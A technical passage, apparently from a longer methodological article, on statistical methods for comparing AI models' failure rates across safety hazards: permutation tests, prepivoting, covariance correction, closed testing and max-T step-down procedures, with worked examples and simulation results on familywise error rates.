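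A similar problem arises on shared items when the developer compares more than two models and shuffles all their labels within each item. Suppose an original model A, a compressed copy B, and an unrelated model C have equal failure rates. A and B disagree on 2 percent of the prompts, and each disagrees with C on 20 percent. With 0/1 scores and equal failure rates, the variance of the difference between two models' scores on one prompt is their disagreement rate. These variances determine the correlations between the differences, because A − B is (A − C) − (B − C).

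After the shuffle, each difference is between two models picked at random, so every pair has the average disagreement rate, 14 percent. Any two differences with the same first model or the same second model have a correlation of exactly one half.

| | Real data | Labels shuffled within items |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of A − B | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Variance of A − C and of B − C | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Correlation of A − C with B − C | 0.95 | 0.50 |
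| Correlation of A − B with A − C | 0.16 | 0.50 |

With raw differences, a test of A against C at the 5 percent level would reject about 10 percent of the time under the null hypothesis. A test of A against B would almost never reject, so a developer would have little chance of detecting whether compression had harmed the model. Studentization corrects the variances but leaves the correlations at one half.

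The remaining error is small in this case. The threshold for the largest of the three t statistics, computed from the shuffled data, is 2.34, and with the real correlations this gives an FWER of about 4.4 percent instead of 5. It cannot rise far above 5 percent for any other correlations. By Šidák's inequality, the chance that at least one of several jointly normal statistics with mean zero exceeds a given absolute value is never greater than if they were independent. That limits the large-sample FWER to 5.6 percent for three models and 6.4 percent for six (15 pairs). Wrong variances are therefore the more serious problem when models share their items, and studentization removes them.

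### Prepivoting step by step

Prepivoting also corrects for the correlations, by converting the largest statistic into a probability before the permutation test makes its comparison. Rudolf Beran introduced it in the 1980s to improve bootstrap tests and confidence intervals. *Multivariate and multiple permutation tests* (Chung and Romano, 2016) applied it to the largest of several studentized differences in a permutation test, then used such joint tests to decide on the separate hypotheses by closed testing. Fogarty extended it to a broad class of statistics.

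For five hazards and two independent sets of prompts, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Compute t for each hazard and take the largest absolute value, M.
2. Draw a new sample with replacement from each model's own prompts, keeping the five scores on a prompt together. Subtract the observed differences from the new ones, studentize the results, and record the largest. After, say, 200 such draws, let u be the share of these maxima that are no larger than M.
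3. Shuffle the model labels across all the prompts and compute M for the shuffled data.
4. Repeat the bootstrap of step 2 inside the two shuffled groups, which turns the shuffled M into a probability as well.
5. Carry out steps 3 and 4 for 999 shuffles. The p-value is 1 plus the number of shuffled probabilities that are at least as large as u, divided by 1,000.

Step 2 removes the observed differences, so 1 − u is an ordinary bootstrap p-value. The procedure therefore amounts to a permutation test whose statistic, u, is one minus the bootstrap test's p-value.

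The method works because the probabilities have the same distribution in the real and shuffled data. A continuous random variable put through its own distribution function becomes uniform between 0 and 1. The real maximum and the shuffled maximum have different distributions, but the method puts each through an estimate of its own distribution function, so both become approximately uniform under the equal-mean null hypothesis. In the example with correlations of 0.2 and 0.8, a maximum of 2.37 becomes 0.95 in the shuffled data but only 0.92 in the real data, so it is no longer significant at the 5 percent level. If the models' distributions are identical, the test is exact however rough the bootstrap estimate is, because the analyst applies the same entire calculation to every shuffle.

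### Gaussian prepivoting

Gaussian prepivoting gets the probability from the normal distribution that the differences follow in large samples, rather than from the bootstrap. For each shuffled data set, the analyst estimates the covariance matrix of the differences and calculates the probability that a normal vector with this covariance has a maximum no larger than the one observed in that data set.

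With a single difference, the probability is Φ(t), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Φ(t) rises with t, so it puts the shuffles in the same order and gives the same p-value. Gaussian prepivoting and studentization are therefore the same test in this case. Fogarty shows that this holds whenever studentization leads to a limiting distribution without unknown quantities. Another example is the version of Hotelling's statistic that estimates a separate covariance matrix for each group. It combines all the hazards into one weighted sum of squares, which in large samples follows a chi-squared distribution whatever the correlations are.

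The largest of several t statistics has no such fixed limit, because its distribution depends on the correlations among them. Studentization is therefore not enough for this statistic, and this is where it differs from prepivoting.

*Gaussian Prepivoting for Finite Population Causal Inference* (Cohen and Fogarty, 2020) adapts the method to experiments on a fixed set of subjects, where only the treatment assignment is random. An evaluator would be in this position if they had a fixed list of expensive agent tasks and assigned half at random to each of two models. Like the sign-flip test on a fixed list, the adapted test is conservative in large samples when the models' results are equal on average but not on every task.

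The method is conservative because it uses a covariance estimate that errs on the large side. The true variance depends on how the two models' results on the same task vary together, which we can't learn from the data because nobody sees both results.

### How well prepivoting works, and what it costs

Fogarty's simulation with 15 outcomes resembles a comparison of two models on 15 hazards with different prompts. In the first group, which had 30 percent of the observations, the outcomes were independent and strongly skewed. In the second, they were normal with correlations of 0.8. The two groups had the same mean on each outcome, so every rejection was false. The table gives rejection rates for the largest t statistic at a nominal level of 5 percent.

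| Total observations | Studentized only | Gaussian prepivoting | Bootstrap prepivoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 33.0% | 31.0% | 10.5% |
| 500 | 20.1% | 19.1% | 7.6% |
| 1,000 | 13.9% | 13.2% | 5.9% |
| 5,000 | 8.2% | 7.7% | 5.3% |

Gaussian prepivoting corrects the correlations but barely improves the result, because the correlations in this design are low. The covariance formulas give about 0.07 between any two of the 15 real differences and about 0.27 between any two shuffled ones. At both values, the largest statistic behaves almost as if the differences were independent. Most of the false rejections come from skewness, which the bootstrap accounts for and the normal approximation does not. Even so, an error rate of 10.5 percent with 150 observations is twice the nominal level.

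Prepivoting makes a larger difference to statistics that assume equal variances. When Hotelling's statistic pooled the two groups' covariance matrices, the permutation test rejected 82.0 percent of the time with 150 observations and 68.6 percent with 5,000. Bootstrap prepivoting reduced these rates to 15.9 and 5.5 percent. In another simulation, Fogarty used a pooled variance estimate to compare all pairs among four groups of unequal size and variance. With 2,000 observations in total, bootstrap prepivoting reduced the error rate from 21.7 to 5.4 percent.

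In theory, the studentized test's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and bootstrap prepivoting makes it shrink in proportion to 1/n. In the two-group simulation with opposite skews, prepivoting cut the false-positive rate at 100 observations from 9.0 to 5.5 percent. Fogarty's conditions for the faster 1/n convergence require at least one of the distributions to be continuous, but failure counts and harm grades are discrete. Evaluators can still rely on the test's validity in large samples, but they should not count on the error shrinking as fast as 1/n.

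The procedure runs one bootstrap on the real data and another on each shuffle. With 999 shuffles, it recalculates the statistic 200,000 times if each bootstrap uses 200 draws, or 500,000 times with the 500 draws that Fogarty uses in some simulations. That is a lot of computation for a simulation study with thousands of data sets, but a modest amount for a single evaluation, since each recalculation only averages a table of a few hundred rows and requires no new model responses.

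### Correcting the covariance directly

Munko and Sattler (2026), in *Covariance Correction for Permutation Statistics in Multiple Testing Problems*, published in April, consider the nested loops impractical for many applications and replace them with a matrix multiplication. Let θ̂* be the vector of shuffled differences, Σ̂* the estimate of its covariance matrix, and Σ̂ the estimate for the real differences. The method replaces θ̂* with

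Σ̂^(1/2) (Σ̂*)^(−1/2) θ̂*.

The right-hand matrix removes the correlations produced by shuffling and scales each component to variance 1. The left-hand matrix then gives the components the covariance of the real data. With a single difference, the formula reduces to a ratio of standard deviations. For the developer with 400 old and 100 new grades, it multiplies every shuffled difference by 0.30/0.18, or about 1.7.

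The formula requires (Σ̂*)^(1/2) to have an inverse, which is not always so, and the paper treats three cases.

**In the first case, the shuffled covariance matrix has full rank,** meaning that no difference is a linear combination of the others. This is usually true when comparing five new models with one old model, but never when comparing all pairs among three or more models, because A − B = (A − C) − (B − C).

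**In case 2, the matrix is singular, but its positive eigenvalues are all different.** The method rescales the shuffled differences along the matrix's eigenvectors, the directions in which the differences vary independently. An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, and the sign the software returns may depend on the data. Munko and Sattler give an example in which this turns a normal variable into its absolute value. They prevent this by multiplying each eigenvector by a random sign.

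**Case 3: some eigenvalues may be equal.** Equal eigenvalues leave even the directions undetermined, so the method rotates the directions at random wherever the estimated eigenvalues are too close to tell apart. The analyst has to choose what counts as too close. The paper recommends using the methods for the first two cases whenever they apply.

When the developer compares all pairs of models, shuffling labels within shared items produces the third case. The shuffle treats all K models alike, and a short calculation shows that this makes the K − 1 positive eigenvalues equal. However, Munko and Sattler also allow a change of parameters. The developer can apply the correction to the differences between each model and one reference model, where the first case holds, and then compute the remaining pairs from the corrected values.

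### What the simulations show about the correction

In the main simulation, Munko and Sattler compared five groups with a sixth, using 2,000 simulated data sets per setting and 1,999 shuffles for each. The competitors were studentized permutation tests with a Bonferroni correction and two methods that rely on the normal approximation, one of them also with Bonferroni. With equal group sizes, most settings gave error rates close to 5 percent for every method. The hardest of these settings had lognormal data, which are strongly skewed, and standard deviations that rose from group to group:

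| Observations per group | FWER, competitors | FWER, covariance correction |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 13.7–14.9% | about 9% |
| 28 | 9.0–11.3% | 5.9–7.0% |

With 56 observations per group, the competitors still had error rates above 8 percent. Bonferroni's guarantee does not depend on correlations, so wrong correlations cannot explain its high error rate. The individual p-values must have been too small, as in Fogarty's simulations with skewed data.

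Rare failures in safety evaluations can produce grades about as skewed as the lognormal data in the simulation. If a grader gives a 0 to 97 percent of responses and a 3 to the rest, the grades have a skewness of 5.5, compared with 6.2 for the lognormal distribution. An evaluator with a few dozen graded prompts per model should therefore expect error rates above the nominal level even after the correction.

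A second simulation had four groups with four outcomes each, much like four models judged on four hazards, and between 5 and 40 observations per group. It tested the six pairwise comparisons, each with a studentized statistic that combined the four outcomes. Error rates were 2.7 to 4.6 percent for the corrected permutation tests and 3.0 to 4.4 percent for the Bonferroni-adjusted permutation tests. For methods based on the normal approximation, they ranged from 8.0 to 48.6 percent. When Munko and Sattler used a simpler statistic that adds up the squared differences, every method's error rate exceeded 5 percent, reaching up to 9.4 percent.

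The correction gained little power over Bonferroni-adjusted permutation tests. With the largest groups and normal data, it found all the real differences in 38.1 percent of the data sets, compared with 35.1 percent for Bonferroni. With skewed data and a shift in the negative direction, Bonferroni did better, with 52.0 percent compared with 43.6 percent for the correction. The correction had a clearer advantage in the first simulation when group sizes were unequal, because the Bonferroni-adjusted tests were then too conservative. In comparisons of all pairs among the six groups, Bonferroni usually controlled the error rate best but was noticeably less likely to find every real difference.

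The correction also gives a weaker guarantee of exactness than prepivoting. A prepivoted statistic uses only the shuffled data set, so the usual proof applies. The corrected statistics also use Σ̂, which comes from the unshuffled data, so exchangeability alone does not guarantee exactness. Munko and Sattler prove a finite-sample bound on the FWER under additional conditions, including that the permuted statistic equals the original one when the shuffle changes nothing. This condition holds fairly generally in the first case. In the other two, the random signs and rotations affect only the shuffled statistics, so it holds only in special situations.

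### Which results apply to shared items

Both papers by Chung and Romano assume independent samples, as do Fogarty's theorems and the three applications that Munko and Sattler develop. A suite that gives every model the same 300 prompts does not meet that assumption.

With two models, a joint test of five hazards needs neither prepivoting nor a correction, because swapping the models' complete sets of hazard scores within each prompt already reproduces the real covariances in large samples. *Randomized Empirical Processes by Algebraic Groups, and Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses* (Dobler, 2019) confirms that this swapping is valid in large samples for a single studentized mean difference.

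Dobler's theory extends beyond this example to any design in which the analyst transforms each observation separately with a randomly chosen member of a group of transformations. An item with scores for six models is one such observation, and shuffling its six labels is one such transformation. A single studentized comparison is therefore valid in large samples here too. But Munko and Sattler point out that Dobler's randomization can also produce the wrong covariance matrix for several comparisons at once.

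Their correction can still be used, because its proof does not require independent groups or even a permutation. Apart from a mild continuity condition on the test statistics, it needs three things, and all three hold if the items are independent draws and the scores are bounded:

- **The real differences are jointly normal in large samples.** This follows from the central limit theorem, since each difference is an average over independent items.
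- **The shuffled differences are jointly normal as well, given the observed table.** The analyst shuffles each item separately, so these too are averages of independent, bounded terms.
- **The estimates of both covariance matrices approach the true ones.** The analyst can compute them from the item-level differences in the real and the shuffled tables. The second estimate has the right target because a shuffled difference averages zero over all the possible shuffles of an item, so variation between items adds nothing to it.

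The same argument covers Gaussian prepivoting. The bootstrap version requires resampling whole items, keeping all the models' scores on each item together. The studentized statistics also require each pair of models to disagree often enough for a stable standard error, which may be hard to achieve for a model and its compressed copy. If the items come in groups with a common origin, all three points need a new proof that uses groups in place of items.

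A developer comparing three or more models on shared items also has a simpler option, which is to compute all the pairwise differences on each item and flip their signs together. In large samples this reproduces the real variances and correlations without a bootstrap or matrix correction. But the joint test is then no longer exact when the models are interchangeable. If only model A fails on a prompt, flipping the signs gives the differences that would arise if B and C had failed and A had not. Three identical models may produce many prompts where one model fails and few where two fail, which would make the flipped table less probable than the observed one.

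Shuffling the labels avoids this because it only moves the failure from one model to another. The developer therefore has to choose between label shuffling with prepivoting, which is exact when the models are interchangeable, and a faster calculation that is reliable only in large samples. If scores are 0/1 and prompts are drawn independently, a third option is to use exact McNemar tests with Holm's correction, which lose some power.

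## How does a joint test become control over each separate hypothesis?

If the largest of the five hazard differences exceeds nearly all the shuffled maxima, the developer can conclude that the models differ on at least one hazard, but can't yet tell which. With closed testing, which Marcus, Peritz and Gabriel published in 1976, the developer can use joint tests of this kind to draw a separate conclusion about each hazard.

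### Closed testing

For any set K of hazards, the intersection hypothesis H_K is that the models behave alike on every hazard in K. Five hazards give 2^5 − 1 = 31 such hypotheses, from those for single hazards up to the complete null, which covers all five. For each hypothesis, the analyst chooses a test that falsely rejects it at most 5 percent of the time. Closed testing rejects the null hypothesis for fraud only if the tests reject all 16 intersection hypotheses that include fraud.

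The proof of strong control takes a few lines. Let I be the set of hazards on which the models really do behave alike.

1. To reject any hazard in I, the procedure must reject every intersection that contains it, including H_I.
2. H_I is true, so its test rejects it at most 5 percent of the time.
3. The chance of even one false rejection is therefore at most 5 percent.

This holds for every possible I and for any dependence between the hazards. The proof doesn't need to add up error probabilities, as the Bonferroni proof does, because no true null hypothesis can be rejected unless the single test of H_I rejects. The developer doesn't know which set I is, so it has to test all 31.

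Holm's procedure is closed testing with a Bonferroni test of each intersection, which rejects H_K if the smallest p-value in K is at most α divided by the number of hazards in K. *Only Closed Testing Procedures are Admissible for Controlling False Discovery Proportions* (2019) recounts that every admissible procedure that controls the FWER is a special case of closed testing. A procedure is admissible, roughly, if no other procedure with the same guarantee rejects at least as much and sometimes more. *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (Xu, Solari and colleagues, 2025) extends the closure principle to other error rates, such as the expected share of false rejections among all rejections.

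How useful the verdicts are depends on the joint test. Suppose two independent hazards each have a p-value of 0.06. Fisher's method, which multiplies the p-values, gives a joint p-value of 0.024, so the developer can reject the intersection but neither hazard on its own. A procedure is consonant if, whenever it rejects an intersection, it also rejects at least one hypothesis inside it. Joint tests based on the largest statistic can make a procedure consonant, because the hazard with the largest statistic is the obvious one to reject.

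### From 31 tests to five

Using the largest statistic also avoids most of the computation. Let c_K be the critical value for K, which the largest statistic in K exceeds in at most 5 percent of the shuffles. Adding a hazard to K cannot lower the maximum in any shuffle, so it cannot lower the critical value. *Exact and Approximate Stepdown Methods for Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (Romano and Wolf, 2005) calls this property monotonicity and bases its method on it.

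Suppose self-harm has the largest observed statistic, and it exceeds the critical value for all five hazards. It then also exceeds the critical value for every smaller set, so a single comparison rejects all 16 intersections that contain self-harm. For the hazard with the next largest statistic, only the intersections without self-harm remain to be tested, and one comparison with the critical value for the remaining four hazards decides whether all of them are rejected. Continuing this way takes at most five comparisons instead of 31 tests.

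The resulting max-T step-down procedure runs as follows:

1. For each hazard, compute a statistic T that is large when the models differ, such as the absolute difference in failures divided by its standard error.
2. Draw 9,999 random swap patterns. Apply each one to whole prompts, so that all five hazards on a prompt swap together, and record the five statistics.
3. Take the hazard with the largest observed T. Count the shuffles in which the largest of the five statistics is at least as large as this T, add 1, and divide by 10,000. If the result exceeds 0.05, stop and reject nothing.
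4. Otherwise, reject the null hypothesis for that hazard and delete its column from the recorded statistics.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the remaining hazards and the same shuffles, until a p-value exceeds 0.05 or no hazards are left.
6. To report an adjusted p-value for a hazard, take the largest p-value computed up to and including its own step.

When the procedure first rejects a true null hypothesis, the remaining set K still contains all of I. The rejected hazard has the largest statistic in K, and therefore also in I. That statistic exceeds c_K, which is at least c_I because the critical values are monotone. A false rejection can therefore happen only if the largest statistic in I exceeds c_I. Romano and Wolf's theorem follows: the procedure has strong control if the critical values are monotone and the test of the intersection of exactly the true null hypotheses is valid. *The sequential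 rejection principle of familywise error control* (2012) treats Holm's procedure, closed testing and Romano and Wolf's method as cases of one such step-by-step scheme.

### Five hazards, beside Holm

Suppose the two models disagree on 20 prompts for each hazard, and 16 of these prompts are the same for all five hazards. On 12 of the shared prompts, the new model fails on every hazard and the old model on none. On the other 4, the old model fails on every hazard and the new model on none. The remaining four prompts are different for each hazard. The new model alone fails on all four for self-harm and for harassment, on three for fraud, on one for weapons and on none for privacy.

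There are 36 such prompts, giving 2^36 (about 69 billion) sign patterns, but the simple overlap makes an exact count possible. The five statistics have a correlation of 16/20 = 0.8 across the patterns. Every hazard has 20 disagreements, so the difference between the two failure counts can serve as T.

| Hazard | New model alone fails | Old model alone fails | Unadjusted p | Holm-adjusted p | Max-T-adjusted p |
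|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 16 | 4 | 0.012 | 0.059 | 0.034 |
| Harassment | 16 | 4 | 0.012 | 0.059 | 0.034 |
| Fraud | 15 | 5 | 0.041 | 0.124 | 0.082 |
| Weapons | 13 | 7 | 0.263 | 0.526 | 0.368 |
| Privacy | 12 | 8 | 0.503 | 0.526 | 0.503 |

Holm compares the smallest p-value, 0.0118, with 0.01 and stops without rejecting anything. In 3.4 percent of the shuffles, at least one of the five hazards reaches a split of 16 to 4 in either direction, so max-T rejects the null hypothesis for self-harm. Harassment ties with self-harm, so the order of the two doesn't matter. At least one of the four remaining hazards reaches the same split in 3.0 percent of the shuffles, so max-T also rejects the null hypothesis for harassment. At least one of the last three reaches 15 to 5 in 8.2 percent of the shuffles, so max-T stops at fraud without rejecting its null hypothesis. A single-step version,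 which uses the maximum of all five hazards throughout, would have given fraud a p-value of 0.105.

The max-T column's two extra rejections depend on stronger assumptions. Holm's column uses exact McNemar tests, which need only independently drawn prompts and equal failure rates. The max-T column also needs either the two models' *sets* of scores to be exchangeable over the hazards with true null hypotheses, or enough disagreements for the large-sample approximation to hold, and twenty per hazard may be too few.

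### The dispute over subset pivotality

The shuffles in the example make the models interchangeable on all five hazards, so they reproduce the complete null. A joint test that is valid under the complete null gives weak control. Gutknecht and Wibral (2023), in *Significant subgraph mining for neural network inference with multiple comparisons correction*, explain why weak control is not enough to conclude that the models differ on a particular hazard. If the new model really is worse on self-harm, the complete null is false. A significant fraud result could then be a false alarm, and weak control does not limit the probability of that error because it covers only the case where all five null hypotheses are true.

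Romano and Wolf construct a case where this fails badly. Two independent normal statistics both have variance 1 if both null hypotheses are true, so the critical value for their maximum is correct under the complete null. But as the second parameter moves away from zero, the spread of the first statistic grows steeply. The first null hypothesis is still true, but its statistic is now very far above or below zero, so a one-sided procedure falsely rejects that hypothesis almost half the time.

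Peter Westfall and Stanley Young, who introduced the max-T procedure in a 1993 book, excluded such cases by assuming subset pivotality. Under this condition, the statistics for any set of true null hypotheses have the same joint distribution whether the other null hypotheses are true or false. Shuffling the data as if every null hypothesis were true then gives the right critical value for every subset.

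For two models and five hazards, the condition is fairly easy to defend. The fraud statistic depends only on the fraud scores, and swapping labels never moves a self-harm score into the fraud column. The shuffled statistics for the hazards in I therefore depend only on the scores for those hazards. If the two models' scores on that set are exchangeable, the joint test is exact. Romano and Wolf make this argument for two independent samples, under a model in which equal parameters imply equal joint distributions, and it also applies to swaps within prompts. Gutknecht and Wibral adapt a method for comparing two groups' brain networks to studies that record the same people under two conditions, where they also swap labels only within a person. They note that nobody had formally established subset pivotality for their application. Their simulations used two independent groups and kept the error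 rate at or near 5 percent. However, they estimated that rate only with identical groups, so they tested weak control and not strong control.

The condition fails when hypotheses share data. Suppose a developer wants to know which hazards one model tends to fail on together, and tests the correlation between each pair among fraud, self-harm and harassment. If fraud is uncorrelated with the other two, two of the three null hypotheses are true. Romano and Wolf point out that in large samples the two corresponding statistics have a correlation equal to the true correlation between self-harm and harassment. Shuffling each column separately imposes the complete null, under which that correlation is zero, so it produces the wrong joint distribution. Here the error only makes the test conservative, because the largest absolute value tends to be smaller among normal statistics that are correlated,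 positively or negatively, than among independent ones.

Romano and Wolf drop the condition. Their proof doesn't compare the complete null with the truth, and it requires only monotone critical values, which the analyst can guarantee by construction, and a valid test of H_I. Their general method is a bootstrap that redraws whole observations, subtracts the observed estimates from the redrawn ones, and uses the same draws to compute the critical values for all subsets. This method works for the correlation example, but only in large samples.

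Westfall returned to the question in a 2008 paper with James Troendle. Gutknecht and Wibral cite that paper for the view that subset pivotality is not very restrictive and holds under minimal assumptions. In *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (2011), Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann cite both Westfall and Troendle's paper and Romano and Wolf's for the point that strong control does not require subset pivotality.

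Much of the disagreement is about what the null hypothesis is. If H_K *means* that the models' sets of scores on K are exchangeable, a permutation test of H_K is exact by definition, and closed testing then gives control over each separate hypothesis with no assumption about how the data arose. The developer needs an assumption to reject "equal failure rates on fraud" and "equal failure rates on self-harm" separately, because both can be true while the pair of scores is not exchangeable. In a master's thesis, *Evaluating the robustness of permutation-based multiple testing methods*, Kisoentewari (2022) simulated cases and controls with unequal variances, correlations or distributions, and concluded that max-T often does not need joint exchangeability in practice. This offers some reassurance for large, balanced comparisons, but the counterexamples with few disagreements still hold.

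### Three models

Comparing three models on the same items creates a more serious problem. If two models perform alike and the third differs, shuffling all the labels mixes the third model's scores with those of the other two.

Suppose models A, B and C answer 1,000 prompts that the developer drew at random. On average, all three fail on 40 prompts, only A fails on 60, only B fails on another 60, and none fails on the rest. A and B therefore have the same failure rate, 10 percent, and C is safer, at 4 percent. The null hypothesis of equal failure rates is true for A and B but false for A and C and for B and C.

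A step-down procedure will reject the two false hypotheses almost every time, since C disagrees with each of the other models on 60 prompts and does better on all of them. The procedure then tests only A against B. In the real data, A and B disagree on about 120 prompts, so the difference in their failure counts has a standard deviation of √120, or 11.0. Exactly one of the three models fails on each of these prompts, and shuffling all three labels assigns that failure to "C" a third of the time. The shuffled A and B therefore disagree on about 80 prompts, which lowers the standard deviation to 8.9. A test at the 5 percent level rejects when the difference exceeds about 1.96 × 8.9 = 17.5, which is 1.6 times the standard deviation in the real data. The developer will falsely report a difference between A and B about 11 percent of the time.

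The joint test of all three models was valid throughout, but it tested only the complete null. *Multiple Comparison of Medians Using Permutation Tests* makes the same criticism of shuffling all groups together when the groups are independent. There are three ways to make a legitimate claim about A and B.

A test that **swaps only A's and B's scores** ignores C's scores, and with 0/1 scores it is the exact McNemar test. *Multiple Comparison of Medians* cites two earlier works that recommend separate pairwise tests like this with a Bonferroni correction. Holm's correction rejects at least as many hypotheses as Bonferroni's. For comparisons of several groups with one control, *Simultaneous multiple comparisons with a control using median differences and permutation tests* also shuffles within each pair separately, but compares each result with the maximum over the pairs. It argues that this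 gives strong control if the distributions differ only in location.

Closed testing requires a test for every set of null hypotheses that could be true together. With three models, only four tests are needed, one for the complete null and one for each pair. This is because if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C, so it is impossible for exactly two of the three pairwise null hypotheses to be true. The developer first tests the complete null at 5 percent by shuffling all three labels. If that test rejects, the developer tests each pair at the full 5 percent, swapping labels only within the pair, with no further correction. If all three models are alike, the joint test limits the chance of any false rejection to 5 percent. If only A and B are alike, the only possible false rejection is for that pair, and the pair's own test limits its chance to 5 percent.

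This shortcut stops working at four models, because A may equal B and C equal D while the two pairs differ. Two true null hypotheses, each tested at 5 percent, could then give an FWER of almost 10 percent. To cover that combination, the developer needs an additional test that swaps A with B and C with D. Each way of sorting the models into groups of equals requires a test, except the one that puts each model in its own group. That makes 14 tests for four models and 202 for six. Romano and Wolf explain that there is no step-down shortcut because each subset has its own set of allowed shuffles, so the critical values need not be monotone.

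Romano and Wolf show that the lack of monotonicity matters only in finite samples, provided that the procedure eventually detects every real difference. With a large enough sample, it will have removed C by the time it reaches A and B, and it then shuffles only A's and B's scores. On shared items, the developer can instead compute every pairwise difference on each item and flip all the signs for that item together. The A–B column then contains nothing from C, and one set of flips serves all subsets, so the critical values are monotone and the step-down shortcut works again. A third option is to keep the three-way shuffle but studentize, which corrects the variance that was wrong in the example.

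### When max-T gains over Holm

Holm protects against the worst possible dependence, so max-T can gain only to the extent that the real dependence is milder. In the five-hazard example, the gain depends on how many prompts the hazards share, and it is small unless they share most of them. For a split of 16 to 4, Holm's adjusted p-value in the first step is 0.059 however many they share. The max-T value is 0.058 if the hazards share none of their 20 disagreements, 0.050 if they share 10 (a correlation of 0.5), 0.034 if they share 16 (a correlation of 0.8), and 0.012 if they share all 20.

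Romano and Wolf found the same pattern in simulations. They tested 40 means with 100 observations each, 20 of them truly above zero, and compared Holm with their bootstrap step-down method at the 5 percent level:

| Correlation between tests | Real effects found, Holm | Real effects found, step-down | FWER, Holm | FWER, step-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4 | 6.3 | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| 0.5 | 6.6 | 7.6 | 3.5% | 4.6% |
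| 0.9 | 6.7 | 12.0 | 1.1% | 5.3% |

With 10 means instead of 40, max-T had a smaller advantage at a correlation of 0.9, finding 3.4 real effects compared with 2.5. A developer with five hazards and moderate correlations would probably gain little from max-T, but one who scores 40 closely related behaviors from the same responses could find many more differences.

Testing can also gain power when some failures are rare. If two models disagree on only seven prompts for some hazard, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/128, or 0.016, so that hazard cannot reach a Bonferroni threshold of 0.01. Tarone's correction, which Gutknecht and Wibral describe, leaves such hazards out of the count. It divides α by the smallest whole number k for which at most k hypotheses could reach a p-value of α/k. Suppose a suite covers 20 hazards, 15 of them with seven or fewer disagreements and five with 20.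 Tarone's correction then divides α by 5 instead of the 20 that Bonferroni uses. It gives strong control without any assumption about correlations.

Max-T gains from the same discreteness if the analyst uses p-values as the statistics, because the sparse hazards never produce a very small p-value in any shuffle. Gutknecht and Wibral measured the combined gain from the two sources by resampling brain networks from 20 people with autism and 20 without. With 40 people per group, the permutation method found an average of 202 differing patterns, and Tarone's correction found 15. The patterns overlap heavily because larger ones contain smaller ones, so this is close to a best case for permutation.

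Meinshausen and colleagues prove that, in one setting, no method of the same type can do better. They compare the single-step procedure with an oracle that knows which null hypotheses are true and how their p-values depend on each other, and sets the largest common p-value threshold that keeps the FWER at 5 percent. As the number of tests grows, the permutation threshold becomes at least as generous as the oracle's threshold for any error rate slightly below 5 percent. The proof requires that:

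- the p-values of the true null hypotheses fall into blocks that are independent of each other, and shuffling preserves this;
- false null hypotheses are few compared with the number of blocks;
- the largest block is small compared with the square root of the number of blocks;
- shuffling reproduces the joint distribution of the p-values of the true null hypotheses, and each individual test is correctly calibrated.

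For example, if 200 tests form 20 blocks of ten identical tests, the oracle rejects at p-values up to 0.0026, while Bonferroni rejects only up to 0.00025. In simulations with 100 to 10,000 tests and strong correlations, the permutation method found 20 to 250 percent more real effects than Holm.

These conditions fit genetics, where thousands of markers form many small clusters and few markers matter, but they don't fit most safety evaluations. Five hazards scored from the same responses form one block, and a new model may well have changed on most of them. The theorem therefore gives a developer no reason to think max-T is optimal for a hazard table, although the procedure remains valid there under its own conditions. Stepping down also matters more in a hazard table, because removing two hypotheses out of five changes the maximum. In genetics, removing ten out of thousands hardly changes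 it, so Meinshausen and colleagues found almost no difference between the single-step and step-down versions.

### If the correlations are wrong

Shuffling can get the correlations between statistics wrong even when each single test is valid. Prepivoting and covariance correction address this error. Without them, the FWER for five hazards still cannot exceed 25 percent, because the critical value for a maximum is never lower than the critical value for any one of its members, so max-T rejects a hazard only if that hazard's own test would reject at 5 percent. If the statistics are jointly normal, the limit is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23 percent. The FWER would reach that limit only if the statistics were perfectly correlated in the shuffles but independent in reality.

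Actual errors are usually far smaller. In the five-hazard example, a split of at least 16 to 4 has a probability of 0.0118 on any hazard whose null hypothesis is true. The chance of such a split on at least one of the five hazards is therefore at most 5 × 0.0118 = 0.059, whatever the correlations. The developer who rejects the null hypotheses for self-harm and harassment relies on the shuffled correlations only to lower this figure from 5.9 percent to 3.4 percent.

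Bonferroni and Holm need only valid individual p-values, so wrong correlations between the tests cannot affect them. A developer can compute Holm's and max-T's adjusted p-values from the same table and mark the findings that only max-T supports.

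## Do the procedures keep their promised error rate on AI evaluation data?

To measure how often a procedure falsely rejects null hypotheses, researchers need data in which they know those hypotheses are true. Real evaluations rarely provide such data, because nobody knows in advance whether two models are equally safe. Researchers therefore simulate scores, shuffle the scores of real models, or compare a model with itself. Studies from 2026 have tried all three methods.

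### Simulated evaluations

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* uses its comparison of eleven strategies to choose the default settings of the evalstats software library. In the simulations, 3 to 20 models answer the same 15 to 1,000 items. The scores are 0/1, grades from 1 to 5, or continuous numbers between 0 and 1. To measure the FWER, the study simulates equally good models, tests the pairs and counts the data sets with at least one rejection. It simulates 500 data sets per setting, and the intended FWER is 5 percent.

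| Procedure and scores | 15 items | 30 items | 50 items | 100 items | 1,000 items | 3 models | 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holm, 0/1 | 0.2% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 2.6% | 3.8% | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| Romano–Wolf, 0/1 | 3.0% | 2.1% | 3.0% | 3.2% | 4.9% | 4.7% | 2.7% |
| Westfall–Young, 0/1 | 1.8% | 3.9% | 6.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| Holm, continuous | 1.4% | 2.3% | 3.2% | 3.5% | 3.9% | 4.2% | 2.3% |
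| Romano–Wolf, continuous | 1.2% | 2.9% | 4.1% | 5.0% | 4.9% | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| Westfall–Young, continuous | 4.9% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 5.1% | 4.9% | 5.0% | 4.8% |

The columns for items average over the numbers of models, and the columns for models average over the numbers of items. Romano–Wolf is the step-down max-T procedure with a bootstrap, and Westfall–Young is the same procedure with permutations. Holm adjusts p-values from mid-p McNemar tests for 0/1 scores. For other scores, it uses Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, which are based on the ranks of the paired differences. Bonferroni has the same FWER as Holm in these simulations because Holm's first step is the same as Bonferroni's and, when every null hypothesis is true, the first rejection is an error.

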